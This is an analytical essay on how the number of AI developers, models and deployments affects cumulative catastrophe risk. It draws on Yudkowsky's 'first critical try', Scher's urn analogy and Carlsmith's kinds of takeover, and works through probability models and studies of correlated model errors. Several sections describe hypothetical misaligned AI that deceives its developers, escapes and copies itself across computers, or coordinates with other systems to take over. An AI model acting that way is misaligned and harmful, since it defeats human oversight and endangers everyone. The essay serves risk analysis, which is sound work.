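# How the number of AI developers and deployments affects the risk of catastrophe

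## The argument and where it comes from

Some researchers hold that the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on how many organisations build dangerous systems and how often, as well as how careful each one is. Even if careful developers keep the chance of disaster from each system low, those chances add up when many developers build many systems, and a single disaster could be permanent. The argument is relevant to whether governments should merge competing AI projects and whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Some critics expect several developers to catch one another's mistakes and keep any one of them from gaining too much power.

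### Models, weights and deployment

The argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning software that can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. This software is built around a model, which is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number that researchers call a weight. In a training run, an algorithm feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, until its output is good enough. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model or alter it.

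Training has two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer and penalising others. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations attempt it. A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads existing capability to more organisations, even when the stronger model's owner keeps the weights private, but it cannot raise the highest level of capability because it needs a stronger model to copy.

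Deployment means putting a model to use, usually after adding other software such as a chat interface, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. A company can deploy a system externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for its own staff and research. Outsiders know little about internal deployment, which makes dangerous systems harder to count. An internal system could cause harm before anyone outside the company had heard of it. Most leading developers sell access to their models and keep the weights on their own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot take it back.

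Frontier developers are the organisations that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. At the end of 2026 they are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all released new flagship models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A looser definition might also include Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. A stricter one would include only Anthropic and OpenAI, since the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes a two-horse race between them in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*.

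### Alignment, and failures that nobody can correct

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned if it does not. Misalignment can occur because developers train a model by rewarding outputs they like, and this does not guarantee that it will produce outputs they like in situations that never came up in training. Developers can usually repair the resulting faults. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, retrain it and release it again.

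The argument depends on a kind of failure that could not be repaired. The usual example is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control. Regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a security association's account of the experts' findings. The extreme case is a system, or a group of systems, with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take over from humanity if it tried. If such a system were misaligned, nobody would be able to learn from the mistake. A critical attempt is building or running a system whose failure could cause such a catastrophe.

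Current AI systems lack the capabilities that a full loss of control would require but are improving in the relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The findings rest on evidence published before December 2025, so they do not cover models released in 2026.

The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects some cases of irreversible failure in other fields of engineering. In 1982 NASA sent new software to its Viking 1 lander, which had worked on the surface of Mars for six years and whose battery was wearing out. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had planned to fix faults by radio, but their update cut the radio link. AI developers likewise plan to correct a misaligned system by retraining it or switching it off, and neither plan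 works on a system that has already found a way around it.

A decade later, NASA lost Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up in its pipes during eleven months of weightless flight. The engineers knew the chemistry and had earlier probes to learn from, but they could not reproduce those eleven months in tests on Earth. These analogies show that competent people can lose a project to a fault their tests don't cover, but not how often AI developers would do so. NASA also survived both losses and went on to land other probes on Mars.

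AI developers find and fix faults in their models all the time, but a project can contain thousands of recoverable errors and still allow only one attempt overall. The essay's example is the fall of France in 1940. French troops could lose many skirmishes without losing the country, but France had one chance to get its defences right as a whole, and the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the fortifications of the Maginot Line did not reach.

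### The first critical try

The best-known source of the argument is "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest organisations to work on alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to build even one that safe.

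In point 3 he argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates a system at a level of intelligence where a misaligned one would kill everybody. One example is a system that can design microscopic machinery, reach the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together. Another is a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He grants that developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a failure at the lethal level because nobody would survive it. He thinks that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, and that most of the danger therefore comes from having no retries.

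Much of the argument depends on how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. If dangerous behaviour appears early and in mild forms, developers will have seen most of the problems before the first critical try. Yudkowsky expects some problems to stay hidden until late. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers, which only a fairly capable system could do.

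Point 4 adds a time limit. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. He reasons that the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors, with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, can do what only the leader could do before. If all the strong actors held back together, they would postpone the limit, but removing it would require both hardware and software progress to stop worldwide.

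He doesn't derive either number. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, which suggests that two years is, if anything, too long. But that comparison is between commercial products, and a government or company might guard a system that could destroy the world much more closely than a chatbot. The number of actors is even harder to check, because it depends on whether a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars keeps falling.

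According to point 5, the leader cannot solve the problem by building only something weak and safe. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop a competitor (he names Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. He infers that the leader would have to use its own AI to stop everyone else through some drastic step, which he calls a pivotal act.

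Yudkowsky does not add up the probabilities of disaster across tries, and on his own view he hardly needs to. If the first critical try has a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster, later tries will probably never happen. The number of tries matters most to someone who thinks each one is fairly safe. If each has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the first will very likely go well, and the overall risk depends largely on how many follow.

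### The urn

Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) had already described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build. Her title alludes to work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

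The urn argument entered the debate about how many AI projects there should be through a comment on a blog post. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024), Hadshar and Davidson considered whether Western countries should merge their competing efforts. They thought a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but that it might provoke China into moving faster and would put a great deal of power in one place. Their best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that merging would do more harm than good.

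Aaron Scher, an AI researcher, replied underneath that they had missed an argument. He compared building each new AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems in some proportion. More projects mean more draws, because more organisations are drawing and they have no common process for deciding to stop. Since a single misaligned system could be catastrophic, he recommended raising the proportion of aligned balls and drawing as few as possible. He wanted a tightly controlled process in which the people in charge inspect each system, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when they are confident about the next one.

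Scher distinguished this argument from the familiar worry about races, since several projects would make more draws than one even without a race. A race leads developers to cut corners, which puts more misaligned balls in the urn, and to draw more often for fear of losing to a competitor.

Scher's key assumption is that destroying humanity, or taking control from it, is easier than protecting it. If one project produced an aligned system three months before another produced a misaligned one, he thinks the head start would help very little. He argues that people die easily and would give in to threats against their families, and engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to him to favour the attacker. He presents these as intuitions, and concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be hard and that some defences would work, though most of those he has in mind amount to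 central control of AI development.

Davidson answered that a single responsible developer might reduce the risk from all the others. It could solve alignment and share the solution, or it could produce strong experimental evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking systems, after which every developer would take more care. On this view, each extra project adds a chance of finding the solution or the evidence. Scher estimated that a shared solution, if it happened, would have about a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk, and that the experimental evidence, if it were produced, would have about a 30 per cent chance. He doubted that companies would give such valuable methods to their competitors. Davidson allowed that extra projects could become harmful on balance once AI was superhuman and could design weapons capable of ending the world. Both therefore accept that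 at some level of capability an additional project could do more harm than good, and much of their disagreement is about when that happens.

### The argument in five premises

The per-attempt risk is the probability that one critical attempt ends in catastrophe, and the cumulative risk is the probability that at least one attempt in a series does.

1. Some AI systems can cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
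2. Each new system of this kind carries some risk of causing one.
3. These risks are at least partly independent, so that a good outcome in one attempt does not settle the outcome of the next.
4. No success cancels the risk from later attempts.
5. The number of attempts keeps growing.

If all five hold, the cumulative risk rises with every attempt, and it approaches certainty if the attempts never stop and the risk per attempt never falls below some fixed level above zero.

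Yudkowsky's three points mainly support the first, fourth and fifth premises. Scher supplies the second and third, and his view of offence and defence also supports the fourth. Some premises are less secure than others. Scher claims only that the draws are "somewhat independent". If every developer relies on the same training method and the method has a hidden flaw, the first critical attempt will probably expose it, and the number of developers will matter less than it does in the urn analogy. The second premise is easy to accept, but its importance can be overrated, because a risk that shrinks quickly from one attempt to the next can add up to a modest total. Davidson's good apple is an objection to the fourth.

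The fifth premise has the most visible evidence. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 44 major models between them in 2026, twelve of those in the six weeks to 18 November, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala. Use is growing as well. OpenAI's economists found in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) that the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to the company's frontier models in late November as in late April. Theft could add attempts that no developer chose to make. In Scher's invented example, a thief with a 50 per cent chance against one large project might have only a 33 per cent chance against each of three smaller ones, yet would succeed against at least one of the three about 70 per cent of the time.

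None of these figures measures the number of critical attempts. The 44 models include small, cheap ones as well as flagships, and requests may be rising only because people are using the same weights more. How fast critical attempts are increasing depends on whether an attempt is a training run, a release or every running copy.

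## What counts as one critical attempt

The per-attempt risk and the number of attempts have to refer to the same unit. Suppose a company estimates a 2 per cent chance that its new model will lead to catastrophe, counting everything the model will ever do. That estimate already includes every running copy, so an analyst who applied it separately to each of 10,000 copies would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was practically certain.

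Critical attempts could be counted by training run, model, release, instance (one running copy of a model) or one user's use of an instance. Two tests help to choose between these units. The first is whether the unit could cause irreversible loss by itself. If it could not, it is not critical. The second is whether it adds a chance of failure that the previous unit did not. A unit that passes only the first test repeats an attempt that people have already survived.

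An attempt is critical because of how bad failure would be, even if failure is very unlikely. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of a sip of bottled water, which is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains poison. The drinker could not learn from a mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. Carlsmith adds that developers may run a system because they believe it is too weak to do serious harm. Running it is then a critical try with respect to whether that belief is true. A count of only the systems that developers thought dangerous would miss the dangerous ones they had wrongly thought too weak to do serious harm.

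### Runs, models, releases, copies and uses

The weights produced by a training run do no harm unless someone runs them. But developers often run a model before its training ends, giving it tools such as a programming environment during post-training, and a sufficiently capable system could do irreversible damage at that stage. A large run usually passes the second test too, since new weights can contain a flaw that the old ones lacked. However, developers also carry out many small experimental runs whose products could not threaten anyone, so counting every training run as a critical attempt would give far too high a number.

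Counting models requires a rule for when a modified model becomes a new one. The European Union needed such a rule for its AI Act, which places duties on model providers. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the large pre-training run. An outsider who modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

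A developer could therefore spend a year retraining a model, give it new abilities, and still have one model in law, though that year might include several critical attempts. An outsider might also undo a published model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and the law would not count the result as a new model. The guidelines determine who has to write documentation, so they shouldn't be faulted for being a poor way to count dangers.

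Releases are easier to see. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, such as by download, cloud service or application. Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects people's rights. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce the EU AI Act's definition of such models, which excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A research model might be the first system able to escape its developer's control, and a count of releases would not include it. Release can still add risk, even for a model that behaved well in the laboratory, because it exposes the model to new users and situations and gives it more opportunities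 to act in the outside world.

A single running copy could pass the first test, since a capable system that escaped could make more copies of itself. It fits the second test less well, because all copies have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, although each copy meets different situations and one of these may bring out a flaw.

Carlsmith counts copies of an AI system as a single agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. A later version that keeps the same goals is part of the same agent, and so is a new system that the old one trains to share them. Systems from different companies that happen to share a goal are separate agents. Copies of one model are also separate if each one's goals concern only its own fate. Carlsmith compares copies to human clones, since a selfish person's clones would be rivals while an altruist's would in effect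 be the same person.

Individual uses nearly always fail the first test, because almost nothing people ask a chatbot to do could end in catastrophe. The exceptions are requests from someone who wants to cause one, for example by building a biological weapon. In those cases, the chance of disaster depends on the user's intentions and skill as well as on the model, so a second malicious user adds to the risk from the first.

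The two tests support defining one critical attempt as the use of one set of weights, together with all the copies that share its goals, in conditions where its failure could be irreversible. A new attempt begins when the weights change enough to bring new flaws or abilities. It can also begin without any training, if somebody gives an existing model control of weapons or a power grid that it could not reach before.

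### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

This unit fits the case in which one system could take over the world by itself. Carlsmith calls that a unilateral decisive strategic advantage and distinguishes it from three kinds that involve several systems. What counts as one attempt and the effect of adding developers both differ among the four kinds.

An AI agent with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other AI, so disaster requires only that it tries. Each such agent counts as one critical attempt. Even if one turns out to be safe, somebody may then build a more powerful one, which is another attempt. People may also not notice when the first attempt is happening.

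Each new developer might build the dangerous agent, as in Scher's comparison with drawing balls from an urn, but also adds to the opposition that such an agent would have to overcome. Carlsmith wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough that no single system could win, which is easier when several developers have similar systems than when one is far ahead. Carlsmith's main worry is an agent that gains power very quickly by copying or improving itself, because it could pull ahead of its rivals before they reacted. Rivals also help less if attack is much easier than defence, as Scher believes. In that case, even a developer some way behind the leader could build a system that nobody can stop, and each new developer mainly adds danger.

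Even in this simplest case, it is unclear what counts as one attempt. Carlsmith notes that a takeover would succeed with some probability, so successive systems may have better and better chances, with no first system that has the advantage. Counting attempts requires a cut-off, such as a 10 per cent chance of success, and any choice will be partly arbitrary.

A group of agents has a coordinated advantage when its members can work together and could take over by doing so, but none could take over alone. The whole group counts as one attempt. If four companies' systems could take over only by acting together, the world faces one attempt of this kind, however many copies each company runs.

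Carlsmith thinks this kind is harder to avoid than the unilateral one, because the most likely protection against one powerful agent is other powerful agents. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, supervising an assistant whose behaviour people cannot follow might take another AI, and resisting an army that uses AI might take AI too. At some point people may be able to restrain one agent only by relying on several others, and all of those agents together might then be strong enough to defeat humanity.

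Carlsmith does not think this is inevitable. People could do some of the restraining themselves, or use non-agentic AI systems and tools whose workings they can verify. The restraining agents might also lack a private channel for planning. He thinks research on preventing AI systems from coordinating is neglected. He expects it to be useful for systems that are only somewhat better than people and difficult for much more capable ones.

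Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that rival superintelligences would not protect people by keeping one another in order. If nobody knows how to align any of them, he argues, they will negotiate a deal among themselves that leaves humanity out. They would be clever enough to divide the gains and would have no reason to spare the Earth for the sake of order. His argument depends on every important system being misaligned. If some were aligned, they could refuse to join the others or report the deal to people.

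More developers lower the risk of a coordinated takeover if their systems fail for different reasons, since more things would have to go wrong at once. They lower it much less if the systems share a hidden flaw. More developers can also raise the risk if competition leads governments and companies to hand more of their defences to AI. Four systems from four companies are probably harder to unite than four from one company, but there is no evidence about how superintelligent agents would bargain.

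A short-term correlated advantage exists when humans would lose control if enough AI agents grabbed power within a short period, each acting for itself and without any agreement. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that they would all happen to start at the same moment, but a war or natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity. One agent's rebellion could also set off the others, which might expect their own position to worsen once people had dealt with the first rebel, or hope to share in its victory. A reader of the essay suggested that almost any outside event could serve as a signal if enough agents were already waiting for one.

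One attempt is then a period of vulnerability, and a single model might go through several. Carlsmith considers this kind of failure harder to avoid than coordination because cutting communication between agents does not prevent it. Additional developers increase the number of agents that might move first, but they might also make the response less uniform, because systems with different training may react differently to the same crisis. Having many developers offers no protection if their systems all react alike.

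In a long-term correlated advantage, the failures can be spread over a longer period. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself across computers in one country. Later an unrelated agent does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people cannot contain it, they lose control, even though the agents never cooperated and may have fought each other. This kind is easier to prevent than the short-term kind because people have more time to deal with each escape before the next.

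It is hard to say what one attempt would be here. No single escape is critical, so the attempt is the whole period, and the urn analogy does not fit because it takes many bad draws to cause the loss. The frequency of escapes matters more than the number of systems. Suppose people need six months to recover from each escape. If escapes happen every eight months, people always recover before the next one. If twice as many developers have escapes at the same rate each, an escape happens every four months and people never catch up. This is the kind of catastrophe for which adding developers most clearly increases the danger, unless the new developers also help find and contain one another's escaped systems.

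Another reader objected that humans could lose control without any AI, or group of AIs, having such an advantage. On this view, a critical attempt is any new process that people can start but probably can't or won't stop, and that has a fair chance of going badly. The reader expects growing AI capability to push people out of important decisions before any takeover. An attempt would then be something like the automation of AI research, which many companies contribute to and which has no release date. One can learn very little about such a process by counting developers.

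### The first try or the last

Some critics object to the phrase "first critical try". They argue that the first general AI systems are likely to be too weak to overpower humanity, and that existing systems are already fairly general and have not done so. They therefore expect developers to get many tries at aligning AI and to learn from them. In their view, the system that finally could disempower everyone would be better described as the last try, and it might not be a purely human one, since earlier AI would probably have helped to build it. They accept that widespread use of AI would be hard to reverse, but they think the same is true of electricity and the internet.

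A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a similar objection. If deflecting a small asteroid counts as a try at deflecting a large one, then humanity's first try at surviving AI might as well have been GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. But if "one-shot" means only that extinction is irreversible, the term applies to every extinction risk and adds nothing to the word "extinction".

Yudkowsky answered in May 2026 that a project can allow only one try even when its parts allow many, a point he illustrates with the fall of France. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that the whole can be retried because its parts can. An athletic shoe company can design a bad shoe and then a better one, but an ordinary start-up runs out of money or loses its key staff only once. He also applies this point to the plan of having several superintelligences police one another. The plan may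 contain many safeguards, but if it fails as a whole, nobody can try another.

The reply is logically correct, and the critics' choice of label does not rebut it. The last safe system and the first dangerous one are adjacent in the same series, so the disagreement is again about how well lessons from weak systems apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky argues that a safe test differs from the real situation partly because it is safe. Lending someone ten dollars shows little about whether to trust them with a billion, because a dishonest borrower can see which sum is worth stealing.

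Several researchers replied that this is a question of degree, and that the essay does not settle it. Sam Marks, who had earlier criticized Yudkowsky, agreed that there will be critical tries, but he thinks preparing with weaker AI can change the odds substantially and that any forecast that leaves this out will be much worse. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, first exploding one a tenth of the size and then one a fifth of the size doesn't help. Small steps reduce a danger only if there is a reason, specific to that danger, why surviving one step makes the next safer.

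How much an attempt counts as a "first" is also a matter of degree. A commenter compared the first rocket to reach orbit with a flight of a space capsule identical to ten that have already returned safely, where little is new except the astronauts. The commenter expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any generation could be misaligned. If two such attempts each had an independent one-third chance of failure, at least one failure would be more likely than not. The series would end once the systems had an alignment method that worked for all their successors.

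Developers could also make some of these attempts less critical without building fewer systems. The commenter suggests realistic tests that the AI cannot recognise as tests, so that it has already faced similar situations before its real use. Monitoring and backup safeguards could make a failure recoverable, so the attempt would no longer count as critical. Two developers who train the same number of equally capable models may therefore make different numbers of critical attempts.

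### Counting one developer's attempts

Suppose a developer trains three successive models, A, B and C. It releases A and C, keeps B for its own research, and runs 10,000 copies of each. Each copy handles 100 requests a day.

| Unit | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 3 | One main run for each model, leaving out small experiments |
| Models, by their weights | 3 | A, B and C |
| Models, under the EU guidelines | 1 or 3 | One if B and C are further training of A, three if each had its own pre-training run |
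| Releases | 2 | A and C |
| Instances | 30,000 | 10,000 copies of each model |
| Uses | 3 million a day | 100 requests to each copy |

Now suppose that A is too weak to do irreversible harm, while B and C could each take over alone. Only B and C pass the first test. If C's training could have introduced a flaw that B lacked, C also passes the second test, and there are two critical attempts, B and C. The number of releases is also two, but it includes A and leaves out B.

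The total could still be one. If the developer used B to train C, and B passed on its own goals, the two would be a single agent under Carlsmith's definition, and C would add little to the danger from B except greater power. If B and C could win only by working together, there would be one coordinated attempt, which would begin when the developer ran them side by side with some way to communicate. The number of short-term correlated attempts would depend on outside events, so two wars while the models were in use might count as two attempts.

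If a second company did exactly the same, the number of runs, releases and copies would double, but the number of critical attempts would not necessarily double. There would be four unilateral attempts if each company's B and C could still take over alone, but perhaps none if the two companies' systems were strong enough to stop each other. A coordinated attempt would still count as one, now with four models involved. It would probably be less likely to succeed than before if the companies had trained their models differently, and about as likely if they had used the same method.

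## How small risks add up over many attempts

Suppose the two companies in the last example make four critical attempts between them, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.5 per cent. If one hidden fault decides all four, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is only 5 per cent. The cumulative risk therefore depends on how closely the attempts are connected as well as how many there are.

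### Independent attempts

The easiest way to find the cumulative risk is to work out the chance that nothing ever goes wrong. An attempt that ends in catastrophe with probability p goes well with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent these probabilities multiply, so the chance that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n. At least one catastrophe happens in all the remaining cases:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

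If each attempt carries an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 per cent, over five attempts and 51 per cent over fourteen. At a risk of 1 per cent per attempt, it takes 69 attempts to reach 50 per cent, and at one in a thousand it takes 693. As a rule of thumb, the chance reaches 50 per cent after 0.69/p attempts, where p is the risk per attempt, so making each attempt ten times safer allows about ten times as many attempts before reaching that point.

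When the total risk is small, adding up the individual risks is nearly exact. Five attempts with a 1 per cent risk each have a total risk of 4.9 per cent by the formula and 5 per cent by addition. Addition overstates the risk more as the total grows, because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. For twenty attempts at 5 per cent each, addition gives 100 per cent, while the formula gives 64 per cent.

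The total risk is the same whether one developer makes twenty attempts or twenty developers make one each. Extra developers matter here because they increase the number of attempts, n. When the risk per attempt, p, is low, doubling n raises the total risk about as much as doubling p. Merging projects so that the world makes half as many attempts would therefore reduce the total risk about as much as halving p. If some developers are less careful than others, p varies between attempts, but the chances of success still multiply in the same way.

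### A flaw that every developer shares

Now suppose that all developers rely on the same alignment method, which has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each attempt independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If it is sound, no attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 5 per cent risk, as before, but five attempts have a cumulative risk of only 9.7 per cent. This is the 10 per cent chance that the method is flawed multiplied by the 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five attempts then fails. Twenty attempts have a cumulative risk of almost exactly 10 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if each attempt had a separate 5 per cent risk. The total can never exceed 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is sound and no attempt fails.

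Most of this risk comes early. The chance that the catastrophe happens on the first attempt is 5 per cent, on the second 2.5 per cent, on the third 1.25 per cent, and so on. The first attempt accounts for half the total risk because its outcome is evidence about the method that everyone is using. If it succeeds, the probability that the method is flawed drops from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, and the risk of the second attempt is about 2.6 per cent. After five successes, the risk of the sixth attempt is less than 0.2 per cent. If the attempts were independent, a success would not be evidence about later attempts, and the sixth would be as dangerous as the first.

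The same reasoning applies to a failure that people survive. In this example, such a failure would prove the method was flawed and raise the estimated risk to 50 per cent for every later attempt that used it. If attempts were independent, one developer's narrow escape would give the others no reason to raise their own estimates.

Early successes are reassuring only if later attempts resemble them. A flaw that becomes visible only above some level of capability could go unnoticed through any number of attempts with weaker systems, and Yudkowsky expects this pattern in systems that deceive their developers. Each large jump in capability might then start a new series with its own 10 per cent risk, and three such series would carry a combined risk of 27 per cent.

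In the general case, all attempts share the same p, but nobody knows its value. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). The number of failures in n attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution. With a = 1 and b = 19, the average p is 5 per cent and the chance that n attempts all go well is 19/(19 + n). After n successes, the risk of the next attempt is 1/(20 + n), so it falls from 5 per cent at the start to 4 per cent after five successes and 2.5 per cent after twenty.

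The table compares four assumptions, all with an average per-attempt risk of 5 per cent.

| What people assume about p | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, attempts independent | 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| Unknown, beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19 | 5% | 20.8% | 51.3% | 84.0% |
| 10% chance that it is 41%, otherwise 1% | 5% | 13.7% | 26.4% | 67.1% |
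| 10% chance that it is 50%, otherwise 0 | 5% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When attempts share the same unknown p, the cumulative risk of two or more attempts is always lower than for independent attempts with the same average risk. But the risk is capped at 10 per cent only in the last row, which assumes that the method might be perfect. In the row above, even a good method fails on average once in a hundred attempts, and the cumulative risk after a hundred attempts is more than two thirds. A shared flaw is the main concern for someone who expects only five critical attempts, but over hundreds of attempts, the small risk that remains in each one when the method works matters more.

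In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one flaw or event disables several safeguards. For example, a flood can disable every backup generator in a basement. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea to a developer that uses ten safety techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If all ten must fail before anything goes wrong, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and one in ten when the techniques always fail together.

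When one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the cumulative risk is lower if attempts tend to fail together. Ten independent attempts with a 10 per cent risk each have a cumulative risk of 65 per cent, while ten that always fail together have a risk of 10 per cent. In AI development, shared flaws among the safeguards around one system raise the risk of each attempt, while shared flaws among different developers' systems lower the cumulative risk for a given per-attempt risk.

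### When each attempt is safer than the last

So far this section has treated the true risk of each attempt as fixed, with only people's estimate of it changing. Developers might also make each attempt safer than the one before. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with every attempt, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 9.7 per cent, however many attempts they make. It cannot be greater than the sum of the separate risks, which is 10 per cent.

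If the risk falls more slowly, the cumulative risk can still approach 100 per cent. Suppose attempt number k carries a risk of 5/k per cent, so that the first three risks are 5, 2.5 and about 1.67 per cent. These risks shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the cumulative risk approaches 100 per cent as attempts continue. As long as no single attempt is certain to end in catastrophe, the cumulative risk levels off below 100 per cent only if the separate risks have a finite sum. This pattern and the faster one both begin with 5 and 2.5 per cent, so developers could not tell from early progress which one they were on.

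With the slower pattern of improvement, the cumulative risk is 11 per cent after five attempts, 17 per cent after twenty and 23 per cent after a hundred, and it takes more than half a million attempts to reach 50 per cent. A constant risk of 1 per cent per attempt adds up to less at first, with a total of 4.9 per cent after five attempts. The two totals are nearly level after twenty attempts, but after a hundred the constant risk has added up to 63 per cent.

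If risk falls with each attempt, the effect of having more developers depends on how much they learn from one another. If five developers share every lesson, their attempts form a single series, and if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each attempt, the total stays below 9.7 per cent. If each developer goes through its own series, starting at 5 per cent, the total is about 40 per cent. A newcomer adds little danger if it starts at the level of risk the others have reached. The arithmetic does not establish whether risks do fall in this way or how lessons spread between companies.

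### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure whether models from different companies make the same mistakes in tests, but not how strongly catastrophes are correlated, since none has happened. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs drawn from more than 350 models, counting how often both picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more answers to choose from, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

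Coming from the same company explained little of this overlap in mistakes. On the first leaderboard, two models from one company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two similarly accurate models from different companies. On the second, the difference was about 7 points. More accurate pairs of models also made the same mistakes more often. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Someone counting companies would have treated these two models as independent attempts.

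Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The pattern was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training makes models more alike. If the trend continues, the most dangerous systems will also be the most likely to share a flaw.

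Evidence from programming partly contradicts this trend. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems and found that programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the stronger a model was, the less its failures resembled those of other models, although programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

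Shared patterns in models' text can predict shared mistakes better than similarity in meaning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions by compressing two models' texts together, because texts with the same underlying patterns take up less space when compressed jointly. It also tests the models on ten sets of questions with definite answers. On a scale of shared mistakes where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs scored about 0.17 and the least similar about 0.09. How similar the answers were in meaning made almost no difference.

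Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) criticise these studies in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, pointing out that two models can fail on the same questions simply because the questions are hard. When they re-analysed data like those of Kim and colleagues and allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also showed that allowing for difficulty can hide real correlation. When they included only OpenAI's models, the mistakes looked unrelated, because the statistical method treated every question that all the models missed as a hard one. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies. If every frontier developer had the same blind spot, there would be no outside models to reveal it, and it would look like an ordinary hard problem.

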